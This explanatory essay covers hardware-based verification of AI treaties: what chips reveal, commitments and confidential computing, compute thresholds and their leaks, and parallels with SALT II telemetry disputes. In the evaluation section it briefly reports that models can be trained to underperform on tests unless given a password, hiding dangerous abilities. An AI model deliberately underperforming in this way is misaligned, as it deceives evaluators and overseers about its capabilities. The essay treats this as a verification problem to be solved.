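# Verifying AI treaties in hardware without exposing model secrets or military uses

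## What must be confirmed and what must stay secret

Hardware verification of an AI treaty means using AI chips, or devices attached to them, to produce evidence that a state or company is keeping an agreed limit on AI. No such treaty exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Research on verification is further along than the diplomacy. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other scholars, examined how the two countries could turn goals for AI into claims that each can check. Experts disagree about whether hardware verification can work between rival states. Their estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier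 AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

A state that limits its own AI while a rival carries on may fall behind. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). For rivals to believe that a state is keeping to a limit, they need a way to check, and the check has to reach the chips. But the chips also hold the information their owners most want to hide. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that states fear other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear competitors will get hold of the insights behind their lead.

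Researchers propose minimum disclosure, which means releasing only the information needed to decide whether a party kept a rule. Ideally, the check releases only a verdict of "compliant" or "not shown to be compliant".

### AI chips and why a treaty would watch them

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has many billions of weights. The architecture is how the units are laid out and joined. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Inference means using the trained weights to turn a request into an answer. AI chips are processors built to do this arithmetic quickly, and developers link thousands of them together. The *International AI Safety Report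 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Chips are easier to monitor than electricity or software because they are bulky, countable and hard to do without. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up almost no physical space. Only a few companies make chips, and one of them, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

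Testing only the products that companies sell would miss too much, although it would be much less intrusive. A disinformation operation or a secret research project has no public website to test. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester and provide a better-behaved model, and questioning a model cannot establish how it was trained.

Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. That threshold exempts personal computers and small laboratories, but it also leaves gaps. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), so a fixed amount of computing gets easier to hide every year. Computing is also spread beyond a few giant buildings. Epoch AI counts more than 60 very large sites, some still under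 construction, whose combined capacity equals about 12 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or only around 27% of the world's deployed AI computing (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

Verification needs to cover inference as well as training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in AI capabilities have come increasingly from work done after initial training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A treaty that counted only initial training would miss much of this progress.

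### The secrets on the chips

The weights are the most valuable single item, because anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying for the research or the training. Once the weights are out, nobody can recall them, and a thief can remove the model's safeguards and run it unmonitored.

The next secrets to protect are the model's architecture and training methods, which include the network's design, the training code, and hyperparameters, settings such as how large a step each adjustment takes. A rival that learned them could not copy the model directly, but it could build its own sooner. Companies take this danger seriously even with evaluators they have invited in. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its top-level conclusions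 about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, which a rival state would be unlikely to do if the other side had picked the evaluator.

What counts as a secret in this group can change, though. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. Laboratories rarely share such curves, which help forecast how strong a model will be. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own curve a month earlier.

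Some of the secrets in training data and user traffic belong to people outside the company. The training data may include licensed or private material, and customers' requests can contain medical questions, unreleased source code or legal advice. A leak would harm people who never agreed to any treaty and leave the company answerable to its customers.

Military uses are the hardest case. An adversary that learned what a defence ministry's models do and what data they use could look for ways to defeat them. Yet leaving these sites out would severely weaken many agreements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on secure devices attached to AI chips, suggests that checking government and military data centres could matter even more than checking commercial ones. A partial remedy is to locate AI data centres away from sensitive military installations,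 which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends because many checks need substantial access to the premises.

The last items are the locations of sites and how busy they are. A list of data centres could serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues think this risk is acceptable, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Much of the information is public anyway. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public sources to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI computing equipment, and about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Activity levels are more sensitive than locations, because a sudden jump in use could reveal that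 a big training run had begun, or that a military user had become busy in a crisis.

### The Prover and the Verifier

Computer scientists call the two sides of such a check the Prover and the Verifier. The Prover is the company or state whose chips are checked. The Verifier, which may be a rival state or an international body, wants evidence that the Prover is complying. In a treaty between two powers, each would play both roles.

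A Prover may hide a violation, for instance by running a forbidden training job and reporting a harmless one, and a Verifier may use the inspection to steal secrets. Cankaya and colleagues address both risks in the requirements for their device, which records traffic at the edge of a data centre. The Prover must not be able to smuggle significant amounts of information past the device, and the Verifier must not be able to extract the Prover's proprietary information from it.

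*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. To deter such a Prover, a check only has to make getting caught likely enough, and random sampling can do that. If a fraction *p* of the Prover's records is false and the Verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however many records there are. Sampling also helps secrecy, because nearly all the records stay closed.

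By the same formula, if only one record in a million is false, those 3,200 checks catch it about 0.3% of the time. Sampling therefore suits violations that must leave many false records, as months of work on thousands of chips would, but it is nearly useless against a violation that fits into a single record. The method also assumes a covert adversary, which excludes a state that has decided to break the treaty openly and take the consequences.

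Deterrence works less well against a Verifier that steals. A Verifier that discovers a forbidden training run three months late can still impose sanctions or leave the treaty, but a Prover that discovers a theft that late cannot get its weights back. The Prover's safeguards therefore have to prevent theft, which is a large part of the case for using machines instead of human inspectors. As Harack observes, people remember what they see, whereas both sides can read a program line by line beforehand and confirm that it keeps and sends nothing beyond the agreed result.

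The Verifier also has secrets to protect, including the contents of its tests. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge. A Prover that knew the questions could also train its model to pass the test in a way that defeats the test's purpose.

### Four technical tools

A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data now so that someone can check it later. The Prover runs a file through a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can in practice recover the file from the string or find a second file with the same string. If the data are short enough to guess, the Prover adds a long random number before hashing so that the Verifier cannot find the data by hashing every possible answer. Suppose that on 1 March a company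 hashes the log of a training run that used 9,000 chips and gives the Verifier the resulting 64 characters. In June the Verifier asks for that log to go through a confidential check. If the company has changed 9,000 to 4,000 since then, the new hash will not match the one from March. A commitment does not show that the log was true to begin with, because the company could have written 4,000 in March.

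Attestation helps close that gap. It is a signed statement by a piece of hardware about what it is and what software it is running. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, so the Verifier can trust the statement only as far as it trusts that nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip.

Confidential computing uses hardware isolation to let an approved program use data that the program's operator or other parties cannot read. The Prover can supply an encrypted model and the Verifier an encrypted test. The hardware runs only the program both have approved, and a signature confirms that the result came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried this in a pilot. Harack thinks the technique is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a great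 power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says that using the technique to prove to a regulator what AI chips ran still needs research and development.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could use one to prove that a training run stayed under a limit without showing any of the run, and the Verifier would not need to trust any chip. But in 2023 Shavit judged such cryptographic methods too inefficient for frontier training.

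### From an early design to four subgoals

Shavit's own proposal was an early attempt to combine such pieces, and later designs borrow much of its vocabulary. It had three parts. First, built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in its memory, and attestation would show that this software was running. Second, the developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would then sample chips at random, match hashes of the snapshots to hashes of the transcripts, and confirm through a secure procedure that retraining from the transcript would produce the same weights. Third, governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock. The proposal aimed to keep weights, training data and hyperparameters confidential throughout.

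Shavit presented this scheme as a list of problems still to be solved and acknowledged its limitations. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. The scheme would work only if the most capable models continued to require large training runs, and it did not address forbidden models once someone had copied their weights elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues widened the problem to cover inference and divided it into parts to show which part a given device solves. They adapted a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. The Prover first declares its large chip collections and what it does with them, preferably through technology that keeps the contents confidential. The Verifier must then confirm four things.

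| Subgoal | How a Prover might cheat | What the check touches |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declared models and outputs were generated as claimed | It reports a small training run in place of the large one it carried out | Weights, code, training data, user traffic |
| 1.B: they have the required properties | It honestly declares data with banned biological sequences and hopes nobody notices | The model and its data, and the Verifier's tests |
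| 2.A: the use of known data centres is accounted for | It runs an undeclared job on declared chips | Network traffic, power use, activity records |
| 2.B: no hidden data centres or chip collections exist | It builds a secret site | Locations, chip purchases and shipments |

Meeting all four subgoals rules out any large forbidden use. If one fails, the others do not make up for it, because a sensible cheat would target the weakest one. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate a whole regime's detection rate as roughly that of its worst subgoal, though they add that a Prover might also combine small violations of several kinds.

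Confidentiality is mainly a concern for the first three subgoals, because those checks need evidence from the machines that hold the models, the data and the users' requests. The search for hidden sites relies on sources outside the Prover's computers, such as satellites, shipping records and informants, and declaring who owns which chips reveals far less than declaring what the chips are doing. Military sites are a partial exception, because a government may regard even the existence of a data centre as secret.

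## Choosing the fewest quantities a treaty needs reported

Negotiators can solve much of the secrecy problem before anyone builds a device, because the wording of a rule determines what the Prover has to report. To keep the report small, they can write the rule, find the least information needed to tell whether a party complied, work out what else that information reveals, and then make the information coarser.

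### Starting from the rule

Suppose a treaty bans training any model with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The parties would still have to decide whether to count reinforcement learning (the later stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) and the computing that produced artificial training data. They would also have to decide how to count new models that start from an old model's weights. This confusion has already come up. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, only a later clarification on Twitter established that the figure included reinforcement learning.

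A report contains too little information if a compliant Prover and a cheating Prover could both truthfully submit it, and more than the rule requires if two compliant Provers would submit different reports. By this test, a report on any yes-or-no rule needs to state only whether the Prover complied, and any numbers are unnecessary.

Reported numbers are still useful when the two sides have no equipment they both trust to compute a verdict. A Verifier has little reason to believe a Prover that reports only "compliant", but it can compare a declared chip count with satellite images and sales records. Better equipment for computing the verdict therefore reduces how much the Prover has to report.

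What a treaty needs reported also depends on its subject. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements into five families. If states share knowledge about AI, the recipient needs to know that it is authentic and complete, and the sender needs to know that the recipient is guarding it. A state that gives chips to another wants evidence that nobody is using them against its interests. States that pool resources in a joint project usually learn enough from the project's own institutions. A system for detecting AI emergencies needs extensive access to running computations.

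The fifth family, regulation, covers limits on a model's size, the data and methods that go into it, and its behaviour. The Oxford report rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It rates the prospects for verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as much worse.

Within regulation, a cruder rule can often be checked with less sensitive information. For example, a treaty could limit how many chips a party may connect together. The Verifier would inspect how the hardware is arranged and learn nothing about what the chips were computing. But the limit would also slow down lawful work. Harack and colleagues think it could make very large models slower and more expensive to build, but probably could not prevent them. A rule aimed only at forbidden training runs would avoid slowing lawful work, but the Verifier would have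 to examine the runs themselves.

### What each quantity proves and gives away

Six quantities are often proposed for reporting. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were in use. A model fingerprint is a hash of the model's weights.

| Quantity | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The most computing a party could do | What the chips did | Scale of investment, and possible targets if listed by site |
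| Chip-hours | How much of that capacity the party used | Whether it was training models or serving customers | Busy and quiet periods |
| Total training operations | Whether a run stayed under a size limit | What the model is for and what it can do | Approximate cost, and the model's size if the amount of data is known |
| Training-versus-inference share | Whether a party moved computing from building models to running them | The absolute amounts, and what the models did | Research priorities and customer demand |
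| Model fingerprint | Whether the model in use is the approved one | How the developer built it and what it can do | How often the developer changes models, and which sites run the same one |
| Evaluation result | Whether the model passed an agreed test | Abilities that the test missed or the model concealed | The model's strengths and weaknesses |

Chip counts are the easiest quantity to disclose, because outsiders already estimate them. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Replacing an estimate with an exact number in a treaty declaration would be a fairly small loss of secrecy for a company and possibly a larger one for a military.

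Chip-hours reveal more when reported alongside total operations. Suppose a company reports 24 million chip-hours on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Those chips could have done about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. If the company also reports that its training run took 3.5 × 10^25, the Verifier can divide the actual total by the possible total and learn that the company runs its chips at about 40% of their theoretical speed. That efficiency takes engineering effort, and a competitor would like to know how far it has to catch up.

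Some companies have begun to consider publishing how they divide their computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow: compute allocation, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish a few percentages, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, research that makes AI more capable takes up 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% during one.

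The percentages are accurate only if whoever sorts the jobs does so honestly. A company could relabel a capabilities experiment as safety work, or move it to computers outside the accounts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather miscount harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does.

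Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, although they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The reports published under their method would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. A rival would probably learn more from those descriptions than from the percentages they are meant to support, so report designers should count the supporting evidence as part of the disclosure.

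A fingerprint, by contrast, identifies a model very precisely and reveals nothing about its weights. But a developer that updates its model every week would need a new fingerprint approved each time, which would let the Verifier follow its release schedule.

Evaluation results come closest to measuring what models can do, which is what most people want a treaty to control, but they are also the least settled measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A developer can also train a model to do badly on a test unless the user supplies a password, so a model that displays no dangerous ability in a test may still have one.

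### How two harmless numbers disclose a third

The third step, working out what else a report reveals, is easy to get wrong because quantities combine. Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, running the network forward takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

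Meta's published figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model are 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 15.6 trillion tokens. Rearranging the formula gives

N ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 406 billion parameters.

The model actually has 405 billion parameters. Meta lost nothing by this because it also published the model's size and weights. But a company that keeps its models closed would have revealed its network's size to the Verifier just by reporting those two numbers.

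The estimate is less exact for some other models. Many recent ones use only part of the network for each token, and for these the formula gives the size of the active part. The estimate also gets worse as reinforcement learning takes up more of the total training compute. Even a rough size helps a competitor estimate what the model costs to run.

The Verifier might learn the number of operations from the treaty and get the token count from a research paper or a former employee. A Prover therefore has to consider what each figure would reveal to somebody who already knows the others, or will soon find them out. American and Soviet negotiators had a related problem with missile telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight.

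Coarser reports limit the damage by revealing less information, which can be measured in bits. A report that can take one of *n* equally likely values releases log₂ *n* bits, so the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question releases one bit. Suppose the Verifier knows beforehand only that a training run took between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. A report to two significant figures could then take 90 values in each factor of ten, or 270 altogether.

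| What the Prover reports | Possible answers | Bits released | Model size the Verifier could infer from 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 operations | 270 | 8.1 | 401 to 411 billion parameters |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | 3 | 1.6 | 107 billion to 1.07 trillion |
| Below the limit of 10^26 | 2 | At most 1 | Anything under 1.07 trillion |

The verdict releases less than one bit if the Verifier already expected it. A Verifier that was 90% sure of compliance gains only log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.15 bits, from hearing "compliant". But the number of bits doesn't measure how much the information matters. A single bit could confirm that a particular site trains models for an air force. Small answers can also add up. Testing nine well-chosen limits one after another would recover the two-digit figure in the first row.

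### What coarsening costs the Verifier

Reporting only whether a run is below the limit reveals the least about the run, but the Verifier cannot see when a Prover is approaching the limit, because runs at 1% and 99% of it both produce the verdict "compliant". These verdicts also don't help the Verifier decide whether the limit is set at the right level.

Reporting ranges restores some of that warning. If a company moves from the 10^24 band to the 10^25 band, the Verifier knows that its largest run has grown. The parties could negotiate the width of the bands and make them narrower near the limit, where the Verifier has most reason to care. But a company whose runs are close to a boundary would reveal more than one in the middle of a band, because when it reports crossing the boundary, the Verifier learns almost exactly how large its largest run is at that moment.

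Delayed reporting protects information that loses its value with age. A developer might worry much more about revealing a large run that began last week than one that ended last year. It can give the Verifier a commitment to the record at once and open the record later. Harack and colleagues note that Verifiers generally want short delays and Provers long ones, though both might accept shorter delays to make the agreement more stable. With a six-month delay, a cheating Prover could finish a three-month forbidden run and use the resulting model for months before the Verifier opened the record. That may be too late if the treaty is meant to stop a rival from gaining a brief but decisive lead.

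Reporting one total for many sites hides what each site is doing, but it also makes a false entry for one site harder to find, because the Verifier cannot compare the total with the power supply of any particular building. The total hides less when the figures for some sites are public. If a company declares 60 million chip-hours over three sites, and the Verifier knows that two of them used 30 million and 20 million, it can work out that the third used 10 million. The same subtraction could expose the activity of a military site that the treaty exempts from separate reporting.

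Averaging over time has similar limits. The Oxford report warns that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak secret data even when the chip uses confidential computing. Power totals over longer periods remove that danger, but they still allow an accurate estimate of how much computing the chip did and may help to identify what kind of work it was. Coarsening has to target a particular secret, because a method that protects the weights may not hide the activity level.

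### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Several governments have already used total training operations to decide which models a law covers. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules on exporting AI technology, used a threshold of 10^26. This measure is appealing because developers can estimate the total before training starts, and small laboratories can tell that they are exempt.

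Fixed thresholds cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A treaty body that expected to examine a handful of models would be overwhelmed, and each additional model would add more secrets to protect.

More seriously, they can miss the models that matter. The disclosure about Claude models came in the post where Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. Some of the models below 10^26 operations set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan attributed this to fast progress in algorithms. A treaty that limited training to 10^26 operations, or began scrutiny at that point, would have allowed all of those models.

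IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish also admitted that publishing the information had a competitive downside. AI companies normally keep their training compute secret, and outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's. The company disclosed only that most models were below 10^26, without exact totals, but this was enough to change the argument about where a legal threshold should be.

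The forum user backslashN thought the news was bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters that nobody watches might soon be able to produce dangerous models. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute. The arithmetic is also somewhat reassuring for a run of 10^26 operations. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, well inside the range that Baker and colleagues want to monitor. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 2,900 H100s for the same period, close to the bottom of their range, and newer chips would reduce the number further. Lowering the threshold therefore fixes the legal problem but makes hidden sites harder to find.

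A cap on compute would not stop algorithms from improving. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. The analysis suggests that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, even very strict caps such as the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Any fixed limit on operations would therefore allow stronger models each year.

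A limit could instead use pretraining loss, which describes the model rather than the effort that went into it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, Radar Digital reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. These comparisons are rough, since the two companies measure loss on different data and the tests used different settings. A limit on loss alone could also push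 developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring other safety risks.

Anthropic's alternative combines tests of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. This approach is probably a better guide to danger than a count of operations, which is becoming less informative, but it requires laboratories to disclose far more sensitive evidence.

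The parties must choose the quantities and limits themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that confirming that a model used fewer than X operations, or scored below Y on a test, does not establish that X or Y addresses the danger. The treaty also needs a way to change its limits, which is difficult if the Verifier has only been told that the Prover complied. One solution is for the Prover to keep committed records that the parties can later test against a new limit without revealing the old totals.

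### When totals cannot decide the rule

In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya raises the broader objection that states may want rules about which models run and how people use them. Cankaya's examples include requiring approval of AI systems before anyone deploys them, even inside a company, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. Total training operations and the share of computing used for training would reveal little about compliance with such rules.

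The test for sufficient information shows that the objection is correct. Two data centres could run the same approved model on the same number of chips for the same number of hours, one to answer customers' questions and the other to write propaganda under false names. Their chip counts, chip-hours, shares and model fingerprints would all match, so no combination of those reports could distinguish them. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and expects that a system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models and secret training.

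Cankaya therefore wants evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass (each time an input runs through a network) and links it to the hardware and time. This evidence would contain customers' requests and the model's answers, so Cankaya limits disclosure by separating the capture of evidence from its release. The Prover keeps the readable records on its own premises, and the Verifier receives only commitments to them. The Verifier can later select records at random for examination in a secure environment, which releases an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand. The confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

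This mostly answers the objection. Minimum disclosure limits what reaches the Verifier, and a one-bit verdict can be based on a very large amount of evidence. If the treaty changes, the parties can also approve a new program to examine the same records without replacing the hardware.

But the safety of the arrangement now depends on the equipment. If the secure environment in Cankaya's design fails, it could expose user data and trade secrets, whereas the Verifier cannot obtain a model's weights from a system that reports only chip counts, even if that system fails completely. The added risk isn't justified for a simple cap on computing, because a coarse declaration with a threshold verdict would expose less. A coarse declaration can't verify a rule about uses, so the parties have to decide whether they trust the equipment enough to have such a rule at all.

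## What the missile telemetry disputes showed about disclosure

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice about how much a party must report for a rival to check a limit on missiles. They disagreed over telemetry from missile test flights. The Prover was the country testing the missile, and the Verifier was the rival listening in. Treaties signed in 1979, 1991 and 2010 each set a different rule for when the tester could hide its signals.

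### What a rival could learn from a test flight

Telemetry usually carries various measurements over 40 to 60 radio channels, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The signals are meant for the tester's own engineers, but a rival with antennas in range can also record them. Those antennas are part of a state's national technical means, the satellites, radars and other remote intelligence equipment it uses to monitor a treaty.

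Analysts can use the recordings to estimate how heavy the missile was at launch, how long its engines burned and how often it manoeuvred to release reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads down through the atmosphere. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* adds throw-weight, which is roughly a missile's payload. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, defined throw-weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and the devices that help them get past defences.

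An analyst can estimate throw-weight from acceleration, because mass equals force divided by acceleration. Suppose a missile's last stage pushes with 100,000 newtons just before it burns out, and telemetry shows an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared. Ignoring gravity, the missile's mass at that point is 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage has a mass of 800 kilograms, the throw-weight is 1,200 kilograms. The release mechanism has its own small motor. If that motor pushes the 1,200 kilograms with 1,200 newtons, the acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, and it jumps to 1.2 when a 200-kilogram reentry vehicle drops off. The analyst can count these jumps to work out how many warheads the missile could carry.

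SALT II's limits depended on such estimates. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5%. In the example above, 5% of the throw-weight is 60 kilograms, too small a difference to show in a satellite photograph. The treaty also capped launchers for missiles whose reentry vehicles could each be aimed at a separate target. It classified missiles by their performance in tests, so one flight with two such vehicles could bring every launcher for that type of missile under the cap, except launchers used only for testing and training.

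### SALT II and the ban on encryption that "impedes verification"

Soviet engineers had been encoding some of their telemetry channels since the mid-1970s, and American negotiators wanted them to stop. But the subject involved secret intelligence capabilities, so for several years the US government forbade its negotiators to mention telemetry, even while they pressed for limits on "deliberate concealment measures". The Washington Post reports that a Soviet negotiator eventually brought it up.

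Some American officials wanted to encrypt as well. In *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, Brandwein told a CIA colleague he was "really worried" that the US Air Force would encrypt American telemetry, and suggested ways to change its plans. If the Air Force had gone ahead, the United States would have found it much harder to object to Soviet encryption.

In July 1977 a White House committee decided to push for a ban on every form of telemetry denial. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, reserved judgment on whether to propose the ban to Moscow yet. Accounts conflict on the position the United States then took. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the U.S. negotiator Edward Rowny remembered it as "No encryption, period." The Washington Post reported that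 the United States never proposed a complete ban, mainly because its negotiators thought the Soviets would refuse.

The dispute became serious in July 1978, when the Soviet Union tested its largest missile, the SS-18, and sent much of the telemetry in code. By December the two sides were bargaining over a narrower rule. Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, seemed to have agreed on 21 December to ban any denial of telemetry that impeded verification. But Gromyko had not yet acknowledged that denying telemetry could ever impede verification, and the Soviet side had not withdrawn its claim that telemetry was irrelevant to it. If that claim stood, the Soviet Union could accept the ban and still encrypt everything.

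Vance therefore tried to tie the rule to an example. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance (1978) reports telling Gromyko on 23 December that the encryption used on 29 July would violate even the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict this and promised to recommend the modified text to the Politburo.

This silence did not settle much. On 21 December, while the ministers were meeting, the Soviet Union had tested another SS-18 with coded telemetry. The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979) reported that the United States then told Moscow this test was another example of what the new provision would ban. Moscow had not replied by the end of January.

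President Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. Article XV prohibits interference with the other side's national technical means and deliberate concealment that impedes verification. An attached common understanding allows each side to encrypt telemetry, but bans deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The understanding does not specify which measurements verification requires.

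### The cost of saying which channels mattered

A Verifier cannot enforce this wording without revealing its own intelligence. Suppose a test uses 50 channels and the Soviet Union encrypts 30 of them. If the United States complains about channel 17, it discloses that its antennas can pick up that channel and that its analysts know what it measures. Soviet engineers could then move the measurement elsewhere or weaken the signal. If the United States complains about all 30 channels, the Soviet Union can answer, perhaps correctly, that many of them have nothing to do with the treaty. If the United States doesn't specify any channels, the Soviet Union can decide for itself which ones the treaty covers.

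SALT II sent disputes to a private forum, the Standing Consultative Commission. Confidentiality was little help because the only other member was the Soviet Union, the country the United States was keeping the secret from.

American officials probably made the best choice when they cited whole tests, the flights of July and December, as examples. This revealed that the United States had lost telemetry it needed, without identifying the channel. But the resulting rule was vague, because if the next test encrypted a different mixture of channels, the two sides would have to argue again about whether it resembled the examples.

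US officials also disagreed about the need, and some accused Turner of exaggerating how much telemetry mattered for checking the treaty, according to the New York Times. What the United States needed could also change with its equipment. Malcolm Toon, the US ambassador in Moscow, said in hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979) that the loss of American facilities in Iran had been one reason to doubt whether the treaty was verifiable, though secret briefings in Washington had removed the doubt. A Verifier that has lost a listening post may need channels that it could previously do without, so encryption that was lawful could become a violation without the Prover having any way of knowing.

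Rowny called the clause a "Catch 22" because the Soviets promised not to encrypt information that the treaty's provisions covered, then refused to put the information the Americans wanted into the provisions. The clause gave the United States grounds for complaint, so Rowny slightly overstated the problem when he concluded that the promise was meaningless. But the clause didn't give either side a way to show that a complaint was right.

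The complaints soon multiplied. The Soviet Union reportedly sharply increased its encryption around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last head of the US negotiating team, told the Washington Post that, in his "subjective view", the Soviets did this because the United States had made clear that it would not ratify SALT II and would only avoid undercutting it. If Earle was right, better treaty wording alone might not have prevented the increase.

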